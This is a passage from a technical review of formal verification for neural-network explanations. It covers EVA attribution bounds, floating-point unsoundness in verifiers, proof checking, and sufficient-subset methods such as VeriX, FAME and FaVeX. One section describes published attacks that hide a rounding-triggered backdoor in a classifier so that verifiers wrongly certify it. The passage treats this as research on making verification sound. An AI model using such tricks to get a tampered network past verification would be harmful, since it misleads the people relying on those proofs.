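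The averages of U(B) have another weakness as a measure of tightness, because U(B) doesn't affect any of the four metrics. U(B) is the same for all 144 cells of an image, so it adds the same constant to every score. This doesn't change the order of the scores, which is all that Deletion, Insertion and Robustness-S_r depend on. It doesn't change μFidelity either, because all the groups in that correlation have the same size. The metrics depend on the 144 bounds with one cell fixed, and the average of U(B) is only a rough guide to how tight those are.

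All four versions of EVA search the same perturbation set exhaustively, so coverage cannot explain why their μFidelity scores range from .209 to .428. Plain gradient saliency, which looks only at infinitesimal changes and has no coverage guarantee, scored .378 on the same network. EVA scored well below that with interval, Forward or Backward bounds alone, and higher only when it combined all three.

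The bounds also prove little about the digits, since even the tightest average is above zero. The size of the perturbation set may be a bigger reason for this than slack in the bounds. Each pixel could change by up to 0.5, and pixel values presumably run from 0 to 1, the range from which Fel and colleagues draw their random replacements. If so, every pixel can turn mid-grey, and every digit's perturbation set contains the same uniformly grey image. The network assigns one class to this image, so for any digit with a different prediction, the prediction changes somewhere in the set, and no sound verifier could prove that it stays the same.

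### Sampling in place of verification

In a second comparison, Fel and colleagues tested the method without the verifier. They replaced each upper bound with the largest margin among randomly sampled inputs and left the rest unchanged.

| Metric | MNIST, sampled | MNIST, verified | CIFAR-10, sampled | CIFAR-10, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | .101 | .089 | .184 | .164 |
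| Insertion (higher is better) | .621 | .736 | .270 | .290 |
| μFidelity (higher is better) | .378 | .428 | .397 | .352 |
| Robustness-S_r (lower is better) | .067 | .069 | .022 | .025 |
| Time in seconds | 14.4 | 1.29 | 186.6 | 12.7 |

Verification does better in five of the eight comparisons and sampling in three, including μFidelity on CIFAR-10 by a fairly wide margin. One possible reason sampling did better there is that the CIFAR-10 experiments did not use Backward bounds, which had helped most on MNIST. The sampled version subtracts one maximum from another, and both are likely to be too low because random points in a space with hundreds of dimensions rarely come close to the extremes. Neither version offers a guarantee about the difference. Verification's clearest advantage in these figures is speed, as it ran about 11 times faster than sampling on MNIST and 15 times faster on CIFAR-10.

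The published EVA results for ImageNet combine sampling with verification. Fel and colleagues explain the predictions of VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, which is too large for any of their verification methods except intervals. They run sampled inputs through the network up to the next-to-last layer, record the smallest and largest value of each of its 4,096 units, and apply verified bounds from there to the output, so the verifier handles only the last layer. They say this version "sacrifices theoretical guarantees".

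The resulting numbers are no longer bounds of any kind, so the hybrid lacks the guarantee that distinguishes EVA from other methods. The sampled ranges can be too narrow because the samples miss extreme values, which lowers the result. They also treat the 4,096 units as independent, which allows combinations that no image produces and raises the result. These errors need not cancel, and the computation doesn't show which is larger. The hybrid had the best Insertion result of all the methods on ImageNet (.289, just ahead of Grad-CAM++ at .285) and was second on Robustness-S_r. Fel and colleagues also place it second on μFidelity, but their table shows it third with .048, behind RISE (.154) and Grad-CAM++ (.054).

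### Later criticism and alternatives

Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), presents EVA again with the same tables and the same conclusion about tighter bounds. Just before introducing it, Fel writes that he wants to "establish confidence bounds around our explanations". EVA, however, bounds the network's margins. Bounds around the explanation would be something like the two-sided ranges above, which the thesis doesn't compute either.

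The most direct criticism of EVA comes from a paper by Boumazouza and colleagues, one of whom, Mélanie Ducoffe, also co-wrote the EVA paper. They name EVA as an early attempt to combine formal and statistical methods, and add that such attempts "often fail to preserve the mathematical properties of the explanation". They don't say which properties, but the subtraction of upper bounds and the sampled layer on ImageNet would both justify the remark.

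Two recent methods avoid the subtraction by having the verifier prove the explanation itself. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) selects features by checking which satisfy a robustness property aimed at one particular other class. Boumazouza and colleagues look for features that can vary without changing the prediction. They compute one linear upper bound on the margin over the whole set and use it to calculate a contribution for each feature. The margin cannot exceed the bound's value at the original input plus the contributions of the features that vary.

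For the toy network with slope 1/2, the line is d2 − 0.5. Its value at the original input is −0.5, and the contributions are 0 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2. If only feature 1 varies, the margin stays at or below −0.5, which proves that the prediction is safe. With the looser slope of 1, the line becomes −d1 + d2 − 0.5 and both contributions are 1, so the method can no longer show that either feature may vary. It proves less because of the extra slack, but what it proves is still true. In EVA, the corresponding slack raises the score of an irrelevant feature, and the user cannot tell this from the heatmap.

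## Whether the certificate holds for the network that actually runs

A verifier's proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program that runs the network rounds after almost every operation, so its scores differ slightly from those of the exact function. A certificate can therefore fail in practice because rounding changes a prediction. It can also fail because a mistake in the verifier's own code led it to certify something false.

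### How the order of a sum can change a prediction

Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Single precision, the common 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 but only even ones just above that, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again.

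Suppose that a margin is the sum

−16,777,216 − 1 + 16,777,216 + 0.5

The exact value is −0.5, so the prediction does not change. A program that adds from left to right loses the 1 in the first step and ends with 0.5, which changes the prediction, while one that adds the two large terms first gets −0.5. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and gives −0.5 in either order.

Terms this large are unusual. In the toy network, no score exceeds 4.5 and the margin is at most −0.5, while the rounding errors are around a millionth, so the order of addition cannot change the prediction. Rounding could change the prediction when the largest margin in the perturbation set is just below zero.

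Users rarely choose the order of addition. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) list factors that determine it, including the hardware, the software libraries and the number of inputs processed at once. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact function, and practically sound if its bounds hold for every result the running program can produce.

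### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, an exact verifier that passes each query to the commercial optimiser Gurobi. They trained one small classifier on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10, and for each sampled 32 test images that MIPVerify had proved robust. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove that the prediction was fixed. Then they found the highest-margin input in the ball and repeatedly shifted its pixels by random amounts of at most 0.0000002, looking for a misclassification.

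Jia and Rinard tested five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. In 82 of the 320 cases (16 on digits and 66 on CIFAR-10), they found a misclassified input that MIPVerify had ruled out. One fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. These rates don't apply to ordinary photographs, because Jia and Rinard deliberately moved every image to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove.

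Loose bounds protected against false proofs here. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify a margin so close to zero. This protection is accidental, though. When Jia and Rinard could also design the network, they built one for which CROWN gave a false proof, and they found misclassified inputs for all five convolution methods.

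Zombori and colleagues published another attack in 2021, which Szász and colleagues describe and repeat. It uses a network built to cause numerical errors inside the verifier, particularly in the optimisation program that some verifiers rely on. Szász and colleagues' own attack works even if the verifier analyses the exact function without error. It adds a unit to the network that computes a sum like the one above, whose result depends on the precision or the order of addition. That result can switch on a hidden behaviour, or "backdoor", that makes the network misclassify nearly everything.

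Szász and colleagues built these units into a digit classifier, whose accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% when the backdoor was active. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, one altered network had the higher accuracy when it processed ten images at a time and the lower accuracy when it processed them one by one. They then ran eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, on 100 test images. A verifier passed if it certified none of the images as robust.

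| Test | What makes it hard for a verifier | Set-ups that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The backdoor reacts to a precision the verifier doesn't use | 10 of 10 |
| Order 1 | Little: ordinary left-to-right bounds include the backdoor | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | Left-to-right bounds miss the backdoor, other orders include it | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3 | Bounds miss the backdoor in almost every order | 10 of 10 |
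| Zombori and colleagues' network | It provokes numerical errors in the verifier | 3 of 8 |

The last row covers only eight set-ups because one had no suitable version of the network and another stopped with a Gurobi error. Szász and colleagues conclude that none of the verifiers is practically sound. The Order 3 result is partly hypothetical, since that backdoor didn't activate in any of the eight computing environments they tried. They argue that a verifier should find it anyway, because users can seldom list every order their system might use. The other backdoors did activate, so a proof from these tools is weak protection against a network from an untrusted source. If nobody has tampered with the network, a proof is probably at risk only when the margin is very close to zero.

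### Verifiers that prove false statements

Normally, only a counterexample reveals that a proof is false. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, recall that the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every query in one benchmark of the 2023 verification competition. No competing tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou and colleagues therefore planted their own counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs near the edge of a ball while classifying the rest of the ball correctly, then kept the 206 planted inputs that strong attacks failed to find. Any proof of robustness for a ball containing one of these inputs must be false.

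Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. PyRAT and Marabou's 2024 version gave none, but neither could handle the two transformer networks in the set. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared software library that mishandled average-pooling layers. These layers average patches of neighbouring values, and the library handled them correctly only when the patches did not overlap or leave gaps. One configuration of α,β-CROWN "proved" all ten queries on two of the affected networks. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's 2023 version gave 29 false proofs, and its developers suspect that its connection to Gurobi caused them.

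The verification competition has since adopted the idea. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every query in the SoundnessBench section has a counterexample, so a claimed proof probably indicates a bug. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues penalised 8 of 13 tools for incorrect results, but the penalties also cover invalid or missing counterexamples, which may explain most of them. One tool, Agate, received 955 of the 1,135 penalties and supplied no valid counterexamples in the main track. On that year's SoundnessBench queries, α,β-CROWN received one penalty and NeuralSAT eight.

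Rounding makes it hard to tell which tool is wrong when two disagree. Ladner and colleagues, the competition's organisers, run each submitted counterexample through one fixed program. If the program's output misses the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but the organisers don't penalise another tool for claiming a proof. They acknowledge that the answer in such borderline cases depends on the program used.

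### What one false proof does to an explanation

Some methods find a sufficient subset by letting features vary one at a time and dropping a feature from the explanation whenever a verifier proves that the prediction still cannot change. A single false proof can remove a needed feature.

If the range of d2 in the toy network is widened to [−2, 2], the prediction changes above d2 = 1.5, and the correct explanation is d2 alone. If the verifier falsely proves that d2 can vary without changing the prediction, the method drops d2. It then tests d1 with d2 already free. The verifier correctly finds that the prediction can change, so the method keeps d1. The final explanation is d1 alone, which has no effect on the margin. In larger networks too, an exact verifier that makes no further mistakes will reject every later removal, because the missed counterexample is still in the set. The resulting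 explanation fails to fix the prediction and may also include many unnecessary features.

Using many queries increases the risk of a false proof. If each of 784 queries, one per pixel of a digit, had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a false proof, the chance of at least one would be about 7.5%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a bug like the one in average pooling can affect many queries on the same network. The search also tends to produce difficult queries, because it keeps freeing features until the prediction is about to change. This pushes the largest margin towards zero, much as Jia and Rinard did by darkening images.

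A false counterexample does less harm, because it keeps an unnecessary feature in the explanation and running the network on it exposes the mistake. EVA's scores are also less sensitive to rounding, since an error of a millionth in a bound hardly changes a heatmap, but a faulty verifier could still distort many scores.

### Rounding outwards, or changing the network

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For the four-term sum above, adding from left to right in single precision gives an interval of [−1.5, 0.5], which includes both possible results. If the verifier adds the two large terms first, no step needs rounding and the interval contains only −0.5. That interval is correct for the exact function but excludes the 0.5 that the running program may produce.

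Szász and colleagues prove that outward rounding always covers the exact value. It also covers the running program's result if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rule and order of addition, but it can fail if the order is unknown or varies. Sorting the terms by size doesn't solve this, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. In practice, the guarantee requires a fixed computing environment, which may rule out the fastest methods. Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover.

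Another option is to restrict weights and activations to a coarse grid, so that the program can round away any accumulated error and recover the exact result. The binarized networks that Narodytska and colleagues used to check Anchors are an extreme case. Using a coarse grid removes the mismatch, but the user has to deploy a different network, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that there had been relatively little research on training and verifying such networks.

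### Proofs that another program can check

Outward rounding doesn't protect against programming mistakes in the verifier. To help catch those, a verifier can write out its proof for a separate program to check, as logic solvers do. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how the verifier Marabou does this. The proof is a tree that branches wherever Marabou split on the sign of a ReLU's input. Each leaf contains a list of multipliers, which combine the network's equations into a single equation that no permitted values can satisfy.

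For the original toy network, suppose the verifier has to show that the margin m cannot reach zero. On the branch where d1 is positive, the equations and their multipliers are:

- a − d1 = 0, multiplied by 2
- b − d1 = 0, multiplied by −2
- h − d2 − 1 = 0, multiplied by 1
- m − 2a + 2b − h + 2.5 = 0, multiplied by 1

Adding them gives m = d2 − 1.5. Since d2 is at most 1, m is at most −0.5, which contradicts m ≥ 0. On the other branch, a and b are zero, and the same multipliers give the same result. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare. If rounding led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails at that endpoint. The check can also fail when the conclusion is true but the written proof is flawed. A slower solver can then try to repair that part.

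The main drawback of producing proofs, as with logic solvers, is their size. Guaranteeing that proofs are always short would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that removes unnecessary steps, reducing proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%. According to the same paper, there have been only a handful of attempts to add proof production to verifiers. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

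The checker also has to be trustworthy, and Marabou's original one used floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and obtained formal guarantees for the code. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), an earlier stage of this work, offers several checking modes because greater reliability usually limits the checker to smaller problems. Proving a whole verifier correct is much harder, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes it as close to infeasible for a mature tool.

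To establish that a subset is sufficient, only the proof for the last successful removal needs to be checked. That removal left free every feature outside the final subset, so its proof shows that the remaining features fix the prediction. For each remaining feature, a counterexample shows why the method could not drop it, and running the network confirms the counterexample. If the verifier timed out on a feature instead, that feature may be unnecessary, but the subset is still sufficient. The checked proof still applies to the exact function, so the user also needs one of the safeguards against rounding.

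### Explainers with a correctness proof

The program that searches for the explanation can also contain mistakes. Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023) certified computed explanations to address this, but *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) notes that this initial work covers only monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the predicted class. These are much easier to explain than most neural networks. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a method that runs the classifier once with all the free features at their lowest values and once with them at their highest. If both runs give the original prediction, so does every input in between, and no verifier is needed. For a general neural network, a correctness proof would cover only the search, and the explanation would still depend on the verifier's answers.

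## Guaranteed sufficient features

A sufficient subset needs no subtraction of bounds, because a single verdict from a verifier proves it. For an input x with a set B of permitted changes δ, a subset S of the features is sufficient if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in B with δ_i = 0 for all i in S

where f returns the predicted class. This is the strict guarantee described earlier, applied to a perturbation set: no permitted change to the features outside S alters the prediction. Many papers call such a set an "abductive explanation".

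Adding a feature to a sufficient subset leaves it sufficient, because fewer changes remain possible. The full set of features is therefore always sufficient, but it explains nothing, so researchers look for small subsets. There are three levels:

- A subset is sufficient if holding its features fixes the prediction.
- It is minimal if it is sufficient and dropping any one of its features lets the prediction change.
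- It is smallest if no sufficient subset has fewer features.

Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate the difference between a minimal subset and the smallest one with a classifier that has three features. Holding features 2 and 3 constant fixes the prediction, and holding either one alone does not, so the pair is minimal. But holding feature 1 alone also fixes the prediction, so the pair is not the smallest. Some papers call a minimal subset "optimal", which is easy to mistake for "smallest".

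For the toy network with its original perturbation set, even the empty subset is sufficient, but widening the range of d2 to [−2, 2] makes d2 necessary. Which subsets are sufficient therefore depends on the perturbation set, and choosing that set is a separate problem.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard algorithm starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them in some order. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies it to image classifiers and illustrates it with a nine-feature example. The program, VeriX, first lets feature 1 vary, and a verifier proves that the prediction cannot change, so feature 1 stays free. VeriX then lets features 1 and 2 vary together, then 1, 2 and 3, and gets a proof each time. When it also lets feature 4 vary, the verifier finds a counterexample, so feature 4 stays fixed from then on. VeriX goes on to free features 6, 7 and 9 but keeps 5 and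 8 fixed, so the explanation is {4, 5, 8}.

The last successful query proves that the subset is sufficient, and the counterexamples prove that it is minimal. For instance, the counterexample for feature 4 changes only features 1 to 4. Features 1 to 3 are still free at the end, so dropping feature 4 from the explanation would allow this counterexample again. The algorithm makes one query per feature.

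Each query has to include the features already freed, because features that can vary safely on their own may change the prediction together, as in the earlier example with the margin d1 + d2 − 1.5. Boumazouza and colleagues point out, however, that the program can hold several features at once if each produces a counterexample when added separately to the same free set.

VeriX's explanation for a handwritten 2 can look odd to a person because it includes some of the black background as well as some of the white pixels that form the digit. Including background pixels makes sense for a sufficient subset, because white strokes there could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3.

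### When the verifier gives no answer

If the verifier returns "unknown" because of a timeout or a loose bound, the safe choice is to keep the feature in the subset. The subset remains sufficient but may not be minimal.

The table shows how much this can matter for the toy network with its original perturbation set. It lists the subset the algorithm returns with each bounding method, for both possible orders.

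| Bounding method | Trying d1 first | Trying d2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, the two scores separately | {d1} | {d1} |
| Linear relaxation, lower slope 1/2 | {d2} | {d1} |
| Exact search | empty | empty |

With intervals, the bound is 0.5 when only d1 varies and 1.5 when both vary, so the algorithm never proves that d1 is safe to free. It returns {d1}, although d1 has no effect on the margin. The subset is still sufficient, but a reader who takes it as a list of the important features would be misled.

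De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, build the verifier's failures into the definition of an explanation. Their "verifier-optimal" explanations sort the features into three groups:

- Invariants are the features that the verifier has proved can all vary together.
- Counterfactuals are features that produced a counterexample.
- Unknowns are features for which the verifier gave no answer.

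The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns, and holding both groups fixed keeps the prediction the same. The algorithm differs from VeriX only in that it lets a feature keep varying in later queries after an "unknown" verdict. This enlarges the set of permitted changes, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

De Palma and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine features. The standard algorithm frees features 1 to 5, finds a counterexample for feature 6 and times out on feature 7. It then frees feature 8 and times out on feature 9, which gives the explanation {6, 7, 9}. The new algorithm handles features 1 to 6 the same way. When it times out on feature 7, it lets that feature vary in the remaining queries and finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9. Its explanation is {6, 7, 8, 9}, and 7 is the only feature whose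 status is unknown.

If the verifier is exact, there are no unknowns and the result is an ordinary minimal subset. Otherwise, a feature labeled a counterfactual may not be necessary. For example, the new algorithm labels feature 8 a counterfactual, although the standard run proved that {6, 7, 9} is sufficient without it. This also breaks a condition in De Palma and colleagues' definition, which says that the verifier must be unable to prove safety when any one held feature is added to the invariants, because the standard run proved safety with feature 8 added.

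The counterexamples prove that, with the unknowns free, dropping any one counterfactual lets the prediction change. If the counterfactuals are sufficient by themselves, they therefore form a minimal subset, but the verifier could not determine whether they are sufficient.

De Palma and colleagues describe counterfactuals as more important to the classification than unknowns, but which label a feature gets depends partly on how thoroughly the program searches for counterexamples. On one digit classifier, adding a better search raised the average number of counterfactuals from 151 to 196 per image, with the same network, images and order of features. Most of the additional counterfactuals had previously been labelled unknowns.

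### Contrastive explanations and their duality

A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the prediction when only those features vary, whereas a sufficient subset is a set of features that was enough for the prediction the network made.

A subset of features is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If a subset S shares no feature with some contrastive set T, then all of T can vary while S is held fixed, so the prediction can change and S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, the features outside S can change the prediction, so they form a contrastive set that shares no feature with S. The minimal sufficient subsets are therefore the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive set. The same argument works with sufficient subsets and contrastive sets exchanged, so either collection determines the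 other.

This makes counterexamples more informative. In the VeriX example, the counterexample for feature 4 changes only features 1 to 4, so every sufficient subset must include at least one of them. VeriX held feature 4 fixed because it came last of the four, and with a different order it might have held feature 1 fixed instead.

A program can also use duality to find a smallest sufficient subset. It collects contrastive sets from counterexamples, computes a smallest set of features that includes at least one from each, and uses a verifier to check whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the new counterexample supplies another contrastive set and the program tries again. If it is, no smaller sufficient subset exists, because any sufficient subset must include a feature from every collected set. According to Wu and colleagues, such methods are often too slow for large models and inputs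 with many features.

### Why absence does not mean irrelevance

Suppose a classifier takes three votes, each 0 or 1, and returns the majority. The input is (1, 1, 1), and every vote may change. Holding any two votes at 1 fixes the result. Holding only one does not, because the other two can both become 0. The minimal sufficient subsets are therefore {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and no sufficient subset is smaller. The minimal contrastive sets are the same three pairs, since changing any two votes changes the majority.

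If the standard algorithm tries the votes in order, it frees vote 1 and returns {2, 3}. This explanation omits vote 1, although all three votes play the same role. With 21 votes, all equal to 1, there are 352,716 minimal sufficient subsets of 11 votes each, and the algorithm returns one of them.

The proof shows only that the freed features cannot change the prediction while the held features keep their values. The usual wording overstates this result. VeriX calls the freed features "irrelevant", and Boumazouza and colleagues describe freed pixels as having no influence on the model's decision. A feature is dispensable in a stronger sense if it appears in no minimal sufficient subset, because removing it from any sufficient subset then leaves a sufficient subset. In the toy network, d1 is dispensable in this sense, but a single explanation is not enough to prove it.

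### A firm claim without degree, direction or mechanism

Slack in the verifier's bounds can make EVA's scores wrong, but it can only make a sufficient subset larger than necessary. If the verifier's verdicts are correct, the prediction cannot change anywhere in the perturbation set while the named features keep their values. An attribution score alone does not support that conclusion. The guarantee does not settle whether the subset is a faithful explanation.

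A sufficient subset does not show how much each feature matters. If the margin is 10·d1 + 2·d2 − 1 and both features range over [−1, 1], either one can change the prediction alone, so the only sufficient subset is {d1, d2}. This subset does not show that d1 has five times the effect of d2. It also does not show the direction of either effect, because replacing 10·d1 with −10·d1 leaves it unchanged. A counterexample can show one direction of change that alters the prediction, but not how the margin behaves elsewhere.

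The subset also does not reveal the mechanism inside the network. In the toy network, units a and b both respond to d1, and their contributions cancel in the margin. Deleting both units would leave every prediction unchanged, so the sufficient subsets would stay the same too. The explanation therefore does not show whether the network computes d1's contribution and cancels it or ignores d1 altogether.

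### From VeriX to larger networks

Since the algorithm returns only one of many minimal subsets, the order in which it tries the features affects the size of the explanation. VeriX ranks pixels by how much the network's confidence changes when each pixel is set to zero or inverted. It tries the least sensitive pixels first, which is meant to free many of them before the prediction can change.

Its successor, VeriX+, was introduced in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). It lets each feature vary alone by up to ε, uses a verifier to compute a lower bound on the predicted class's score, and tries the features with the highest bounds first. It also tests features in batches. If a whole batch can vary safely, one query frees all of it. Otherwise, VeriX+ splits the batch in half. This gives the same subset as testing one feature at a time, as long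 as the verifier settles every query. Batches save the most queries when the explanation is small, but if all 1,024 features of an input were needed, they would take 1,535 queries instead of 1,024.

On three sample images, VeriX+ reduced the explanation from 187 to 137 pixels for a digit, from 276 to 117 for a traffic sign, and from 208 to 146 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and it ran 8 to 14 times faster. These reductions may be larger than is typical, since the traffic-sign explanation shrank by 58%, while Wu and colleagues report a 38% reduction for the traffic-sign dataset.

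De Palma and colleagues later measured the effect of the order in which features are tried separately. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, explanations averaged 852 features with the VeriX order and 290 with the VeriX+ order. The network, images and verifier were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the order. A large explanation can therefore result from a poor order, even when far fewer features would be sufficient.

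FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, does not need a fixed order. It uses the linear bound described earlier, in which each free feature contributes separately to the margin, and looks for the largest set of features whose total contribution keeps the bound at or below zero. This is a knapsack problem, in which as many items as possible must be chosen without exceeding a limit. With more than two classes there are several limits and the problem is NP-hard, so FAME chooses features greedily. In a single round, the greedy set was on average within nine features of the largest possible set and took about a tenth of the time to find.

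Bounds computed with every feature allowed to vary are often too loose to prove that any feature can be freed. FAME therefore computes bounds for inputs in which at most m features change, tries different values of m and frees the largest batch it can prove safe. It then repeats the process with the freed features allowed to vary. The resulting explanation is minimal only relative to the bounding method. An optional final run of VeriX+ with the exact verifier Marabou removes features that FAME could not.

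The table compares the methods on small networks for handwritten digits (ε = 0.05) and traffic signs (ε = 0.01). Each cell gives the average number of held features and the average time per image.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
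| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. Its explanations for the fully connected traffic-sign network were larger, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe FAME's explanations as "consistently" smaller. On the other three, FAME found smaller subsets using bounds alone than VeriX+ did with an exact verifier, even though FAME had not proved its subsets minimal. A proof that no single feature can be removed is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is short.

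Boumazouza and colleagues also ran FAME on ResNet-2B, a residual network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. VeriX+ with Marabou timed out or ran out of memory on this network. A single round of FAME freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image. They report an average of only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, although its last step can only free more. The averages may cover different images, but they don't explain the discrepancy. By either average, the explanation still contains more than half of the pixels.

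### Explanations for networks with 230,000 activations

According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier methods could compute minimal subsets only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs. Their algorithm, FaVeX, shortens the search in three ways. It tests features in batches until a single feature fails, then tests the rest one at a time. It reuses the verifier's earlier splits. When it adds a feature, it starts the counterexample search from the most promising input of the previous search and changes only the new feature.

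These steps save a lot of time on small networks. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 ReLUs, testing one feature at a time took 468 seconds per image, and testing in batches took 198. Reusing splits reduced this to 111 seconds, narrowing the search for counterexamples reduced it to 25, and switching to single features reduced it to 14. The explanations had 204 features in every case.

De Palma and colleagues then compared standard with verifier-optimal explanations, using FaVeX for both, on two convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify, CNN-3 with about 25,000 activations and CNN-7 with about 230,000. They gave the verifier 60 seconds per query.

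| Network and images | Standard: features held | Standard: time | Verifier-optimal: features held | Of these, counterfactuals | Verifier-optimal: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits | 248 | 45 min | 255 | 160 | 10 min |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 461 | 150 min | 462 | 210 | 19 min |
| CNN-7, digits | 452 | 239 min | 457 | 207 | 74 min |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 731 | 425 min | 733 | 467 | 109 min |

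The standard method found no counterexamples on these networks. It held features only because the verifier timed out, so the run gave no evidence that any of them was needed. The verifier-optimal method held almost as many features, but it found hundreds of counterexamples and was three to eight times faster.

The explanations are still large. On CNN-7, the method holds fixed 457 of a digit's 784 pixels, or 58% of the image. De Palma and colleagues call one standard explanation for this network too large to be meaningful and suggest looking at the counterfactuals instead, which for that digit show a recognisable change of shape. The method does reach networks with hundreds of thousands of activations, but its proof of sufficiency applies to the large explanations, not to the counterfactuals, which are short enough to read. The averages also cover only ten images for CNN-3 and three for CNN-7.

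### The cost of finding a smallest subset

A program can find a minimal subset with at most one query per feature by testing the features one at a time. Finding a smallest subset is much harder. The program must determine whether some subset of at most k features keeps the prediction the same under every permitted change to the other features. It may have to search through the possible subsets, and checking each one is already a hard verification problem.

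*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general neural networks. Σ₂ᵖ lies one level above NP and contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?". Under standard assumptions, even a program with access to a perfect verifier would need to call it exponentially many times in the worst case.

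The problem becomes tractable for the neural additive models that Bassan and colleagues study. Such a model computes a score

β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n)

where each f_i is a small network that reads one feature, and it predicts the positive class if the score is at least zero. Suppose that it does so for x. Let Δ_i be the furthest that f_i can fall when feature i varies. The features vary independently, so the worst total fall is the sum of the separate ones, and a subset S is sufficient exactly when

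sum of Δ_i over the features outside S ≤ score at x

Freeing the features with the smallest falls first frees as many as possible. If the score is 3.2 and the four possible falls are 3, 1, 1 and 1, this rule frees the last three features and holds only the first. An algorithm that starts by freeing the first feature would have to hold the other three, so its subset would be minimal but three times as large as the smallest.

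Computing each Δ_i exactly would take a lot of computation, so Bassan and colleagues narrow an interval around each value until the intervals no longer overlap and the order is clear. The queries for this step involve only the small one-feature networks and can run in parallel. A binary search then finds how many features can be free, using a number of full-model queries that grows logarithmically with the number of features. If two Δ_i values are nearly equal, separating them takes longer, but the number of queries is still at most linear in the size of the model.

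Bassan and colleagues compared this with the standard algorithm, which tried features in order of sensitivity, on three tabular datasets.

| Dataset | Smallest subset: features | Smallest subset: time | Standard algorithm: features | Standard algorithm: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 36 s | 16.3 | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 | 133 s | 3.8 | 408 s |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 5.6 | 318 s | 9.5 | 250 s |

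A minimal subset can be much larger than the smallest one, as on the breast cancer data, where it had about four times as many features on average. On the credit data there was almost no difference, and on HELOC the new method was slower.

They also replaced every verification query with a check of 1,000 evenly spaced points. The explanations took only 5 to 7 seconds and were shorter, with about three features each. However, a verifier could prove only 31% of the credit explanations and 25% of the HELOC explanations sufficient. The explanations were therefore shorter partly because the point checks freed features that were not safe to free.

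Additive models achieve this by excluding interactions between features, which can make them less accurate. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again when components can depend on several features each, even if the number per component stays below a fixed limit. They show that an algorithm can still find a smallest sufficient subset if the interactions are sparse and overlap little. Otherwise, a program can look for a "strongly sufficient" subset, which must fix the prediction even if each component receives its own copy of every shared feature.

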